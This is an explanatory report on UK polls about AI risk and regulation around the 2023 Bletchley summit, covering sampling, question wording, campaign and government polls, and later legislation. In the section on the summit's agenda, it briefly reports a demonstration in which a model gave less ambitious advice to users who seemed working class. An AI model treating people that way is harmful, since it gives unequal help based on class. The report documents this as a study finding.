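# British public opinion on AI risk around the Bletchley summit, autumn 2023

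## The summit, and what polls had shown before October 2023

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire. In the weeks around it, the government, campaign groups such as ControlAI, and polling firms including Ipsos and Savanta published surveys of British opinion on AI, its dangers and its regulation. Some of the results seem to show an alarmed public and others an unworried one. Much of the difference comes from how pollsters found their respondents and worded their questions. Surveys from the year before show the same contrast.

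### How the summit came about

The technology news site DIGIT traced the surge of interest in AI to November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. In 2023, 95% of people in the UK had heard of AI, according to *The tide is changing* (2023), the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's summary of the government's tracker survey.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released what became known as the extinction statement. In one sentence, it called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside such dangers as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though nobody from Meta's leadership. The Center also cited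 a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and presented the statement as affirming growing public sentiment.

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had met the heads of the same three companies in Downing Street that month. On 7 June he announced the summit in a UK government press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, which referred to the experts' warning of the week before. The summit was to focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the event, gave priority to the dangers of misuse, such as an attacker using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and of losing control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass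 automation to existing international bodies and domestic policy, and it kept attendance to around 100 people.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement but said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models, but declined to "rush to regulate".

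Critics thought the government had picked the wrong risks. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, sent Sunak an open letter. They argued that the event was closed to the people AI most affects, and that its agenda dwelt on remote existential risks while workers were already being sacked by algorithm and police forces were using discredited predictive tools (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, called "frontier" an "undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation. Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of engineering, doubted the forecasting behind the agenda and described extrapolation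 as "a very inexact process" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023).

The government replied that other forums already dealt with the wider harms. After the event, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credited officials with a precise scope and judged the summit a substantive contribution to global governance. In the chair's statement, which the UK government published, participants picked out misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. Pollsters faced a version of the same dispute, because they had to decide which AI risks to name in their questionnaires.

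### Public First's poll of March 2023

The fullest British baseline on extinction risk comes from the consultancy Public First, which polled 2,003 UK adults online from 8 to 14 March 2023, eleven weeks before the extinction statement. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reported the results. About a third of respondents had used ChatGPT.

Public First asked for the overall probability that an advanced AI could cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Its summary reports that around half put it below 1 in 100 and 21% put it at 10% or more, but the two figures seem to have different bases. The 21% is a share of the whole sample, while the detailed results give "around half" as a share of those who gave an opinion. In that smaller group, 27% put the probability at 10% or more, which implies that about 78% of the sample (21 divided by 27) gave an opinion.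 On that reading, roughly four in ten British adults (half of 78%) put the probability below 1 in 100, two in ten put it at 10% or more, two in ten fell between, and two in ten had no view.

Of the people who called extinction very unlikely, only 12% thought advanced AI would not arrive within the century, while 61% thought something else was more likely to destroy civilisation.

The public was less worried about AI than about war or climate change. When Public First asked about a list of risks over the next fifty years, 83% were worried about a major international war, 79% about nuclear war and 77% about climate change. For AI, 49% were worried and 46% were not. One in five saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown of civilisation, the lowest share for any danger on the list. From a separate list of risks specific to advanced AI, 49% picked rising unemployment, 39% more dangerous military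 robots and 29% an AI that tries to take over or destroy human civilisation. More people expected advanced AI to make them safer (32%) than less safe (18%).

On policy, 62% supported a new regulator for AI models similar to the agency that licenses medicines. Dupont and colleagues found majority support in every group they examined, whatever the group's estimate of extinction risk. Far fewer people, 20%, thought a ban on new AI research was a good idea, and 42% favoured more government funding for such research.

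An earlier survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), also found support for regulation. In its fieldwork in late 2022, 62% of people in Britain said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 41% wanted an independent regulator to be responsible for its safe use. The first figure had risen to 72% by the 2024/25 round, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?*.

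Public First's evidence predates the summit. Its next report on British attitudes, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), came out in July 2024. It found that 24% put the chance of extinction within a hundred years above 10%. The three-point rise since March 2023 is weak evidence of a trend, because the later figure concerned "a superintelligence", an AI far more capable than humans, while the earlier one concerned "an advanced AI".

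### YouGov's list of causes of extinction

YouGov, by contrast, had been asking one question since 2016. It invites people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), published shortly after the extinction statement, gave these shares for "robots/artificial intelligence":

| Survey | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|
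| 2016 | 5% |
| February 2022 | 7% |
| Mid-2023 | 17% |

AI was the only cause on the list to rise over those last 15 months, but it remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

The question measures how AI compares with other threats, so a respondent who thinks extinction almost impossible can still choose three causes. A growing number of people counted AI among the most likely causes, but YouGov also asked whether an extinction event was likely within people's own lifetimes, and the share who said it was had barely changed, at between 9% and 11%.

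In mid-2023, YouGov found that 64% of Britons thought the government should have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year and 37 points since 2016. This is weaker evidence of alarm than it would be alone, because 62% also wanted plans for meteorites and 88% wanted them for nuclear threats. In another YouGov study, only 17% said their first thoughts about AI concerned its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Still, 68% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively.

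### Samples, weights and the margin of error

Most commercial polls use an opt-in online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for a small reward. The pollster draws a sample from the pool and adjusts it to match the population. A random-probability panel, such as NatCen's, instead recruits from randomly chosen addresses, so that every household has a known chance of being selected. This method is slower, costs more and is uncommon in this field. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 112 studies, most of them academic. Of these, 18% used probability samples, 39% used quotas or weights to make an online sample more representative, and the remaining 43% did none of these.

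Pollsters weight a sample by counting some answers more heavily than others. Suppose women are 51% of the population but 60% of a sample. Each woman's answer then counts as 51/60, or 0.85 of a person, and each man's as 49/40, or about 1.23. The pollster does the same for region, which slightly upsets the balance of the sexes, and then repeats both adjustments until every total matches the population. Public First used this method, called "raking", for age and gender, region and social grade. Raking can only correct for the characteristics included in the weighting, so if people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age, sex, region and class, that bias remains.

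The margin of error describes how far a result might stray from the true figure through the luck of the draw. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

In the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which Deltapoll carried out for the government before the summit, *n* = 1,090. At *p* = 0.5, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is 0.25/1,090, or 0.000229. Its square root is 0.0151, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0297, a margin of about plus or minus 3 percentage points. At 20% the margin falls to about 2.4 points. For the difference between two separate polls of this size, with both results near 50%, the margin is about 4.2 points because both results have sampling error.

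The formula is only approximate for an opt-in panel. It assumes random selection, but panel members select themselves, so nobody knows how likely a given person was to be included. Interviewing more people does not reduce any bias in who joins. Unequal weights add to the uncertainty because some respondents count more than others. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a poll of 1,073 US adults, reports a margin of 3.9 points, where the simple formula gives 3.0. Adjusting for weighting would explain a gap of that kind, since a purely random sample of about 630 people would have a margin of 3.9 points. Small differences between the autumn polls therefore deserve little attention, but YouGov's jump from 7% to 17% is much too large to be explained by sampling luck in samples of the usual size.

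### What a question can measure

Question wording moves results by more than a few points. A prompted question names a risk or policy that people may never have considered. Asking about one risk alone also differs from asking about it in a list. Dreksler and colleagues concluded that AI still ranked low when people weighed it against other global risks, and warned that surveys on AI alone could lead readers to overstate the concern. They also found that questions about how "concerned" people are are ambiguous. One respondent may answer "very concerned" because the event seems likely, another because it would be terrible, even if unlikely. Public First's question about probability avoids that ambiguity, but few people can have worked out such a number before.

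Public First's 2024 survey contains a likely example of agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Dupont and colleagues showed people arguments for keeping the UK at the technological frontier and arguments for responsible development even if China took the lead, and found almost equal agreement with all of them. When respondents had to choose, 39% preferred the frontier and 43% responsible development. A pollster who had tested only one set of arguments could have reported broad support for either policy. Asking people to choose between two positions is usually more reliable, as long as the descriptions are fair and people can answer that they don't know.

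Support for a policy is also a poor measure of its salience, meaning how readily the issue comes to mind and how much it matters to people compared with other issues. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults and estimated that 70% favoured regulating AI through a federal agency, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. These findings are compatible because respondents can agree to a safeguard without giving anything up. Questions about regulation seldom mention trade-offs, such as slower economic growth or less parliamentary time for the health service, so even a large majority in favour may be a poor guide to what voters would give up to get it.

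## The government's own surveys and how it used them

On 27 October 2023, the day after Sunak's speech and five days before the summit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published a survey of opinion on AI safety in nine countries. The CDEI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran the summit. The survey focused on the risks the government had chosen for the summit and the testing it proposed in response, and British respondents strongly supported that testing. Two other official surveys, carried out in the summer and early autumn, asked about AI more broadly. Respondents to those surveys chose job losses as the leading risk, and many expected neither great harm nor great benefit.

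### The nine-country survey

The polling firm Deltapoll interviewed 1,090 UK adults online from 9 to 13 October. It also interviewed between 1,114 and 1,164 people in each of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and weighted each sample to match that country's adult population. The CDEI's summary gives UK percentages only for the two questions on testing. Dreksler and colleagues reported several more UK percentages from the same survey, alongside American figures.

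| Question | UK | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts should test powerful AI | 76% agree | 59% (Japan) to 76% (Singapore) |
| A government-backed AI safety institute should evaluate powerful AI | 62% support | 51% (Japan) to 65% (Italy) |
| Worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | 70% | 69% (US) |
| Worried about AI-enabled biological weapons | 67% | 68% (US) |
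| Worried about losing control of AI | 61% | 63% (US) |
| AI has more risks than benefits | 48% | 49% (US) |
| AI has more benefits than risks | 38% | 34% (US) |
| Agree with the extinction statement | No UK figure in the summary | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) |

In the UK, 76% of respondents agreed with independent testing, 6% disagreed and 18% took no side. The format favoured a high score because Deltapoll asked how far people agreed with a proposal whose purpose was "to ensure it is safe", and mentioned no drawbacks. Agreement bias may therefore account for part of the 76%, but it is unlikely to account for most of it, because respondents did not agree with everything put to them. Support for the extinction statement did not exceed 56% in any country, at least 20 points below British support for testing.

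The CDEI's summary gives only the range of agreement with the extinction statement across the nine countries, so British agreement was somewhere between 40% and 56%. No more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least 31% in each, including the UK, neither agreed nor disagreed or had no opinion. The CDEI's quotation of the statement omits the words "from AI". If respondents saw that version, some may have thought of other causes of extinction, although the rest of the questionnaire would have pointed them towards AI.

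The ten-point lead of risks over benefits is larger than sampling luck would easily produce. For the gap between two answers in one sample, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*).

With 48%, 38% and 1,090 people, this comes to about 5.5 points. People also had mixed feelings about AI. In the UK, the emotion they chose most often was "nervous" (29%), followed by "hopeful" and "excited" (17% each), according to *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

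Half of UK adults (50%) said they did not trust technology companies to make sure that their AI was safe, while 42% said they did, which helps to explain why outside testing was so popular. Support for outside testing was 14 points lower when the tester was a government-backed institute instead of "independent experts". Low trust in government is a possible reason, but the two questions also differed in other ways.

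### The summit's agenda and the AI Safety Institute

Deltapoll's three questions on worry matched the dangers at the top of the summit's agenda. The CDEI's key findings do not cover worry about unemployment, discrimination or misinformation, the subjects that critics wanted the summit to cover. The survey therefore shows that most British adults would say they were worried about the risks the government chose, but not whether they would have chosen the same ones.

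According to its organisers, the summit covered more than these questions. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, told MPs on 8 November that some sessions had dealt with bias and other harms to society. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when the messages it received suggested that the user was working class.

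Deltapoll finished its interviews 13 days before Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, so respondents to the question about an institute were judging the idea before it was publicly his policy. Their feelings about Sunak or his party had less chance to affect their answers than they would have had a month later.

Respondents may not have been judging the institute Sunak announced, which was British. The CDEI calls the proposed institute "government-backed" in its summary, while Dreksler and colleagues describe it as an international body. If the questionnaire used the word "international", the 62% is indirect evidence about support for Sunak's institute.

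Preparations for the institute had begun long before the government polled the public on the idea. Emran Mian, the department's director general for digital technologies, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the institute had grown out of a taskforce whose chair had arrived about six months before. Three leading AI companies had agreed over the summer to give the taskforce access to their models. Mian gave three reasons for a public body, none of which depended on public opinion: companies face commercial pressure to release products quickly, they should not be "marking their own homework", and the science of testing is young enough to need public money.

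### Broader questions from the ONS and the CDEI

On 30 October, two days before the summit, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) released *Public awareness, opinions and expectations about artificial intelligence* (2023), the first results from its series on AI. The fieldwork ran in Great Britain from 26 July to 1 October. Of those surveyed, 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43% thought the two were equal.

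Deltapoll's figures, 48% and 38%, look very different from the ONS's, probably mostly because of the middle answer. They add up to 86%, which leaves little room for a popular "equal" option. If the two samples held similar views, many of the people who called risks and benefits equal in the ONS survey would have picked a side in Deltapoll's, splitting fairly evenly.

The ONS survey found far fewer pessimists than Deltapoll's, but they outnumbered optimists by two to one, compared with about five to four in Deltapoll's. A campaigner could quote the 48% and a sceptic the 28%, both from official surveys. Dreksler and colleagues use the ONS result to warn against relying on a single percentage from a question, because the largest group was in the middle.

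Many people in the ONS sample had a limited basis for a firm view. 55% of those aged 70 and over and 39% of those without a degree said they could hardly ever or never recognise when they were using AI.

The second broad survey is the CDEI's tracker, whose third wave the polling firm Savanta conducted that summer. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* reports 4,225 online interviews between 11 and 23 August. Savanta also telephoned 209 people with very low digital familiarity, such as those who seldom use email or find smartphones difficult. This partly answers the objection that online panels miss people who are uneasy with technology. But the tracker's main percentages come from the online sample alone, and the telephone sample has a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points.

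Savanta asked respondents who had heard of AI to rate its likely effect on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The ONS had used a similar scale in a May survey, which Dreksler and colleagues also cover, but grouped the answers differently.

| Survey | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, May 2023 | 27% (scores 0–4) | 32% (score 5) | 41% (scores 6–10) |
| CDEI tracker, August 2023 | 25% (scores 0–3) | 58% (scores 4–7) | 14% (scores 8–10) |

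The public was optimistic on balance under the ONS's grouping of answers and pessimistic under the CDEI's. Anyone who answered 6 or 7 counted as positive for the ONS and neutral for the CDEI. The CDEI's negative band is also one point wider than its positive band. Opinion may have moved a little between May and August, but the bands alone could produce most of the reversal. The change within the tracker is firmer evidence of a shift in opinion. The negative share rose five points from 20% in summer 2022, well beyond the margin of about two points for samples of that size.

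The tracker's question on risks gave respondents nine possibilities and let them choose up to three. The CDEI reported these shares among others:

| Risk | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI will take people's jobs | 45% |
| Loss of human creativity and problem-solving | 35% |
| Humans will lose control of AI | 34% |
| Cybercrime and terrorism | 23% |
| Decisions that humans cannot understand or explain | 23% |
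| Bias leading to unfair outcomes | 14% |

In the August survey, 34% of people chose loss of control from a list of risks. Deltapoll asked about each risk separately in October, and 61% were worried about loss of control. Some gap is expected from the different formats, but the order of the risks also changed. Cybercrime and terrorism ranked below loss of control in August, while cyberattacks ranked above it in October. The wording also differed, as Deltapoll asked specifically about attacks on critical infrastructure, which sound more serious than crime.

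This list doesn't clearly support either side in the dispute over the summit's agenda. The critics could point to jobs, which ranked first, and the government could point to loss of control, which was only 11 points behind. Discrimination, which mattered a great deal to the critics, tied for last with effects on mental health.

In its commentary, the CDEI emphasised the graver risks. It grouped loss of control and cybercrime as "existential risks" that were "prevalent", and contrasted them with near-term risks, which it said fewer people chose. But 23% chose unexplainable decisions, one of its near-term examples, the same share as chose cybercrime. The CDEI also thought publicity about existential risk before the fieldwork had probably raised the figures, which seems plausible given the extinction statement in May.

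In an open question in the tracker, Savanta asked people for a single word that best expressed their feelings about AI. Of the 3,453 who gave a valid answer, 423, or about one in eight, wrote "scary" or something close to it. This was by far the most common response, and it was the most common even among people who expected AI to be good for society.

Savanta also ran an experiment in which each respondent saw five pairs of hypothetical uses of AI and had to pick the one they preferred from each pair. The uses varied in their task, benefit and risk. Half of the respondents saw each risk alone, and the other half saw it with a safeguard, such as a promise to keep personal information secure. Without safeguards, the task accounted for 61% of the influence on people's choices, the risk for 24% and the benefit for 15%. Adding a safeguard weakened the effect of most individual risks.

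The experiment supports the idea that people value safeguards. It also suggests that they look first at what the AI is for. They favoured using it to detect cancer and disliked using it to mark homework. Deltapoll's questions about "powerful AI" did not specify a purpose.

### What ministers and officials did with the results

The government's use of the Deltapoll survey is clearest in how the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) presented it. The CDEI said it had commissioned the research "ahead of" the summit and announced that it showed "widespread support for AI safety testing". The finding that more people in the UK saw risks than benefits appeared in the last key point. This order suited a government about to host a meeting on testing, but the figures were accurate and the CDEI published the data tables alongside them.

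Twelve days later, Clifford and Mian appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Neither they nor the MPs mentioned the survey or any other poll in 103 questions. The CDEI came up in connection with a transparency standard for public-sector algorithms and the abolition of its advisory board. We cannot tell from this hearing alone whether ministers cited the results elsewhere.

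Both sides at the hearing appealed to public feeling. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member, said that she, like some of the public, found the potential harms "quite frightening". Clifford argued that businesses would adopt AI safely only if the government could "reassure the public that the underlying models are safe", and Mian wanted the institute to work openly to sustain public confidence. The department's own survey was directly relevant to these claims.

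The CDEI survey would have been less help with the committee's main complaint, that the government had no plans for an AI bill. Clifford said nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next models before release, but the agreement was not binding and they could in theory walk away "tomorrow". The survey's key findings do not cover whether testing should be compulsory, so a minister content with voluntary testing and an MP who wanted a law could both have quoted the 76%.

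Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, wrote in the tracker's foreword that the findings would "continue to underpin the government's approach to AI and data". The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, formerly the CDEI, repeated the promise when it released the results on 6 December and said it would also publicise them to industry and civil society. Neither Camrose nor the unit named a decision that the tracker had changed.

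The timing also limited the tracker's role in the public debate. Deltapoll's results came out two weeks after its last interview, in time for the summit, while the tracker's came out three months after Savanta's last interview, when the summit was over. The tracker was a much longer survey with a full written report, so the delay is not evidence that anyone held it back. The delay did mean that people following the summit had the official figures on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but not the official ranking that put jobs first.

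## Polls commissioned by campaigners and political groups

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked the public about bans, legal limits and treaties, while the government's survey asked about testing AI. According to the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, ControlAI wanted a new international safety organisation and strict limits on scaling (building ever larger and more capable models). The results it published on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit, showed majority support for every regulation it reported. As the summit opened, Labour Together, a think tank close to the Labour leadership, used its own poll to argue that Sunak was concentrating on the wrong dangers.

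### ControlAI's poll of October 2023

YouGov interviewed 2,086 UK adults online on 18 and 19 October and weighted the sample to represent the adult population, according to ControlAI's *Poll Results*. The main figures come from ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023).

| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban non-consensual deepfakes | 86% | 5% |
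| Hold technology companies liable for harm | 79% | Not reported |
| Set up a global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% | 8% |
| Prevent AI from rapidly becoming superhuman | 74% | Not reported |
| Make companies register large training runs | 74% | 8% |
| Limit AI models that we don't understand | 69% | 11% |
| Ban "smarter-than-human" AI by international treaty | 60% | Not reported |
| Slow the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% |

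ControlAI paraphrased its questions in this summary. Two closely resemble questions that the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked in the United States. PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* quotes the American wording. Americans supported "an international treaty to ban any 'smarter-than-human' artificial intelligence" by 49% to 20%, and "preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities" by 70% to 14%. British respondents probably saw similar wording, with no argument against either proposal.

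The word "quickly" matters because 74% of British respondents wanted to prevent a rapid move to superhuman AI, while 60% supported the treaty. At least 14% of the sample therefore favoured the first but not the second. ControlAI also reported that 60% wanted policy to prevent superhuman AI outright, though this may be another description of the treaty question.

ControlAI directed its readers to coverage in the *i* newspaper, and other campaigners quickly publicised the results. The Campaign for AI Safety, which was putting up billboards in London, told supporters that the poll challenged the summit's direction. In its headline, it described support for a treaty as support for a "moratorium". PauseAI, which organised a protest at Bletchley Park for the opening day, later listed support for the treaty as "over 60%".

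ControlAI overstated one result. In its first summary, 12% trusted technology chief executives to make decisions about AI in the public interest. In a later appeal for a ban on deepfakes, ControlAI wrote that only 12% of the British public trusted AI companies. Deltapoll had found in the same month that 42% trusted technology companies to make sure their AI was safe. People can doubt that executives will act in the public interest and still expect their companies to sell safe products.

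### The claim of a mandate

ControlAI concluded from these figures that there was a "broad, demographically and politically diverse mandate" for regulating AI at home and internationally. Support was indeed broad, with more than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters wanting to prevent a rapid move to superhuman AI. Supporters of a global watchdog outnumbered opponents by almost ten to one. Agreement across parties was not guaranteed, because political views had strongly predicted attitudes to nuclear power and genetic engineering in the earlier research that NatCen reviewed.

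The international watchdog had the support of 85% of people who voted Remain in the EU referendum and 81% of those who voted Leave. Leave voters were more likely to support the treaty, by 69% to 60%. If each group had about 700 members, sampling error could explain a gap of about five points, so this nine-point difference is probably real. Overall support for the watchdog was 78%, lower than in either group, so support must have been weaker among people who had not voted in the referendum, including those who had been too young.

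It is harder to show that these opinions were firm. Agreement bias would also raise support for every item, though ControlAI treated the majorities on every item as a sign of strength. For example, only 18% said they did not know whether companies should register large training runs, the computing jobs in which developers build models from data. Yet in the ONS survey that summer, many people could hardly ever recognise when they were using AI. Some of the 74% in favour must have approved of registration in general, with little idea of what companies would register.

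None of the published results came from questions that stated a drawback. Sponsors with other aims can get majorities too. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from a Washington think tank that champions innovation, reported that 56% wanted policymakers to move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. Many people could have agreed with both ITIF's and ControlAI's poll statements.

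Campaigners can fairly reply that agreement bias cannot explain why support ranged from 86% for the deepfake ban to 57% for slowing AI down. The slowdown question also came closest to mentioning a drawback, since people who like the technology would see slower progress as a loss, yet supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. YouGov found similar unease in its own survey on 1–4 December 2023, which did not propose any policy. In that survey, 60% were uncomfortable with the idea of an AI more intelligent than the average human, and 26% were comfortable.

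The 2024/25 survey reported by NatCen, which had a better sample, also found general demand for regulation, with 58% saying that an independent regulator should ensure AI is used safely. That is 20 points below support for ControlAI's watchdog, but the survey also recorded preferences for other overseers, including companies. On this evidence, most British adults would have accepted strict rules and few would have objected. The word "mandate" also suggests that voters had weighed the rules against the alternatives and expected the government to act, which ControlAI's poll did not test.

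### Labour Together's case against the summit's focus

*AI-pocalypse?*, written by Middleton and Innes for Labour Together, argued that the guests at Sunak's summit would focus on the distant future and overlook the effects technology was already having on Britain. In Labour Together's polling, the most common concerns were AI spreading misinformation (82%), job losses (73%) and employers using AI to monitor or control people at work (72%), with existential risk fourth.

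Middleton and Innes did not publish the percentage for existential risk, the pollster's name, the sample size or the dates. Existential risk ranked fourth, so its share could have been anything up to 72%. If it was close to that, the public was almost as concerned about existential risk as about jobs, and the ranking would be a poor reason to take the subject off the summit's agenda. The order is believable, because jobs had also ranked above loss of control in the CDEI's tracker and few people think first of human survival when AI comes up.

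They also wrote that attitudes "flip" when pollsters ask about AI instead of technology in general. Of those polled, 53% saw more opportunity than risk in new technologies and 10% saw more risk. Only 11% were more excited than concerned about AI, and 46% were more concerned than excited. But the two questions used different scales, and someone may see more opportunity than risk in AI and still feel more concern than excitement, so an unknown part of the flip comes from the change of question.

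Responses were more favourable when Labour Together asked about particular uses of AI in public services. Its poll found that 69% supported using AI to help hospitals predict admissions and manage beds, and 65% supported using it to uncover benefit fraud. Middleton and Innes reported that usefulness outweighed concern for every application they tested. ControlAI had likewise found majority support for every regulation it proposed. Agreement bias may have inflated support in both organisations' polls.

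The two polls conflict less than the arguments built on them. A person can worry most about misinformation and still support a treaty on superhuman AI. ControlAI's most popular proposal, the deepfake ban, addressed an existing harm. Labour was not against regulation either, and the New Statesman (2023) reported that the party announced a tougher position on it that same week. The disagreement was about which risks should come first, and ControlAI had not asked people to rank them.

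### Polls on regulation since the summit

YouGov polled 2,344 UK adults for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. The results had barely changed. They appear in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) and in Perrigo's TIME magazine report, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025).

| | October 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent rapid development of superhuman AI | 74% | 73% |
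| Ban smarter-than-human AI | 60% (by treaty) | 60% (by law) |
| Hold companies liable for harm | 79% | 82% |
| Trust technology chief executives on AI | 12% | 9% |

Support for a ban changed little over fifteen months of rapid progress in AI. This stability suggests that people were not answering at random, although a tendency to agree with poll statements would produce equally stable results.

The most popular idea in 2025 was a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, which 87% supported. PauseAI also cites an earlier British figure of 83% for a similar requirement, which it attributes to the AI Safety Communications Centre, another group concerned with AI risk. PauseAI gives no pollster, date or sample size for the earlier figure, so the 2025 result is much better evidence.

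Respondents may not have realised how demanding a law requiring proof of safety could be. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe". If nobody yet knows how, requiring proof would amount to banning those systems. Support for an explicit ban was 27 points lower than support for the proof requirement.

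ControlAI also asked people to choose between two approaches, which it described as the current "unregulated approach" and a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". If respondents saw similar descriptions, few would have had much reason to pick the first.

The press reported the poll days before world leaders met in Paris to discuss AI, together with a statement from 16 lawmakers in both major parties calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Perrigo presented the results as a gap between the public and a government preoccupied with growth. On growth, Miotti said Britain could regulate only the few most powerful models and leave the rest of the industry alone. That would reduce the cost of regulation, but ControlAI's published figures do not measure how much cost the public would accept.

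Diffusion's December 2025 survey, *UK Compass*, generally known as the UK AI Compass, drew on YouGov interviews with 2,911 UK adults. Philanthropists funded the work and had no say in its findings, according to Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*. Given a choice, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, and 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines.

Diffusion also asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six subjects. People chose safety by between three to one and seven to one on independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright and children's safety. Opinion was almost evenly split on digital identity and on sharing NHS data with technology companies, where only seven points separated the sides. Diffusion's summary that people "pick safety every time" therefore overstates the results. Even so, the four large majorities are the best British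 evidence that people still support regulation when a question mentions its possible economic drawbacks.

Diffusion is less convincing on trends. It presented its 85% as the continuation of a rising trend that began with surveys by the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes. Those surveys had asked about comfort with AI, so the rise from their latest figure, 72%, may be due entirely to the different question. Diffusion also found that voters leaving Labour were more worried about AI than those staying, and argued that AI anxiety was reshaping elections. But general distrust of government could explain both the worry and the switch away from Labour, and 80% of the sample distrusted the government's ability to control AI.

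Deltapoll's survey of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026 offers a better comparison for measuring a trend. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) compared the results with those from October 2023. The share who saw more risks than benefits in AI had risen from 48% to 52%, and the share who saw more benefits had fallen from 38% to 34%. With samples of these sizes, chance alone could produce a change of just under four points, so both shifts only narrowly exceed the margin of error.

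The Tony Blair Institute used similar worries to argue that Britain should adopt AI faster. In its poll with Ipsos for *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 39% saw AI as a risk for the economy and 20% as an opportunity. The institute treated the gap as a lack of trust that the government should overcome.

### UK legislation by December 2026

Labour promised "binding regulation" of a handful of AI companies in its 2024 election manifesto (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*, Ada Lovelace Institute). In office, it repeatedly delayed an AI bill. By early December 2026, the UK still had no law specifically on frontier AI, and the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tested models only with their developers' consent.

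On 8 September 2026 the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. ControlAI published their letter. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament had scheduled a second reading for 13 November, but backbench bills seldom become law without government help.

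ControlAI had found far more parliamentary allies than the 16 it had in early 2025, though its polls showed no growth in public support for a ban between 2023 and 2025. The former defence secretary Des Browne argued for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, relying on scientists' warnings and the history of nuclear weapons rather than on polls.

Ministers preferred to add to a bill already before Parliament. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told MPs that the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could guard against AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, for example through near-miss reporting (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government then tabled a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain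 is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

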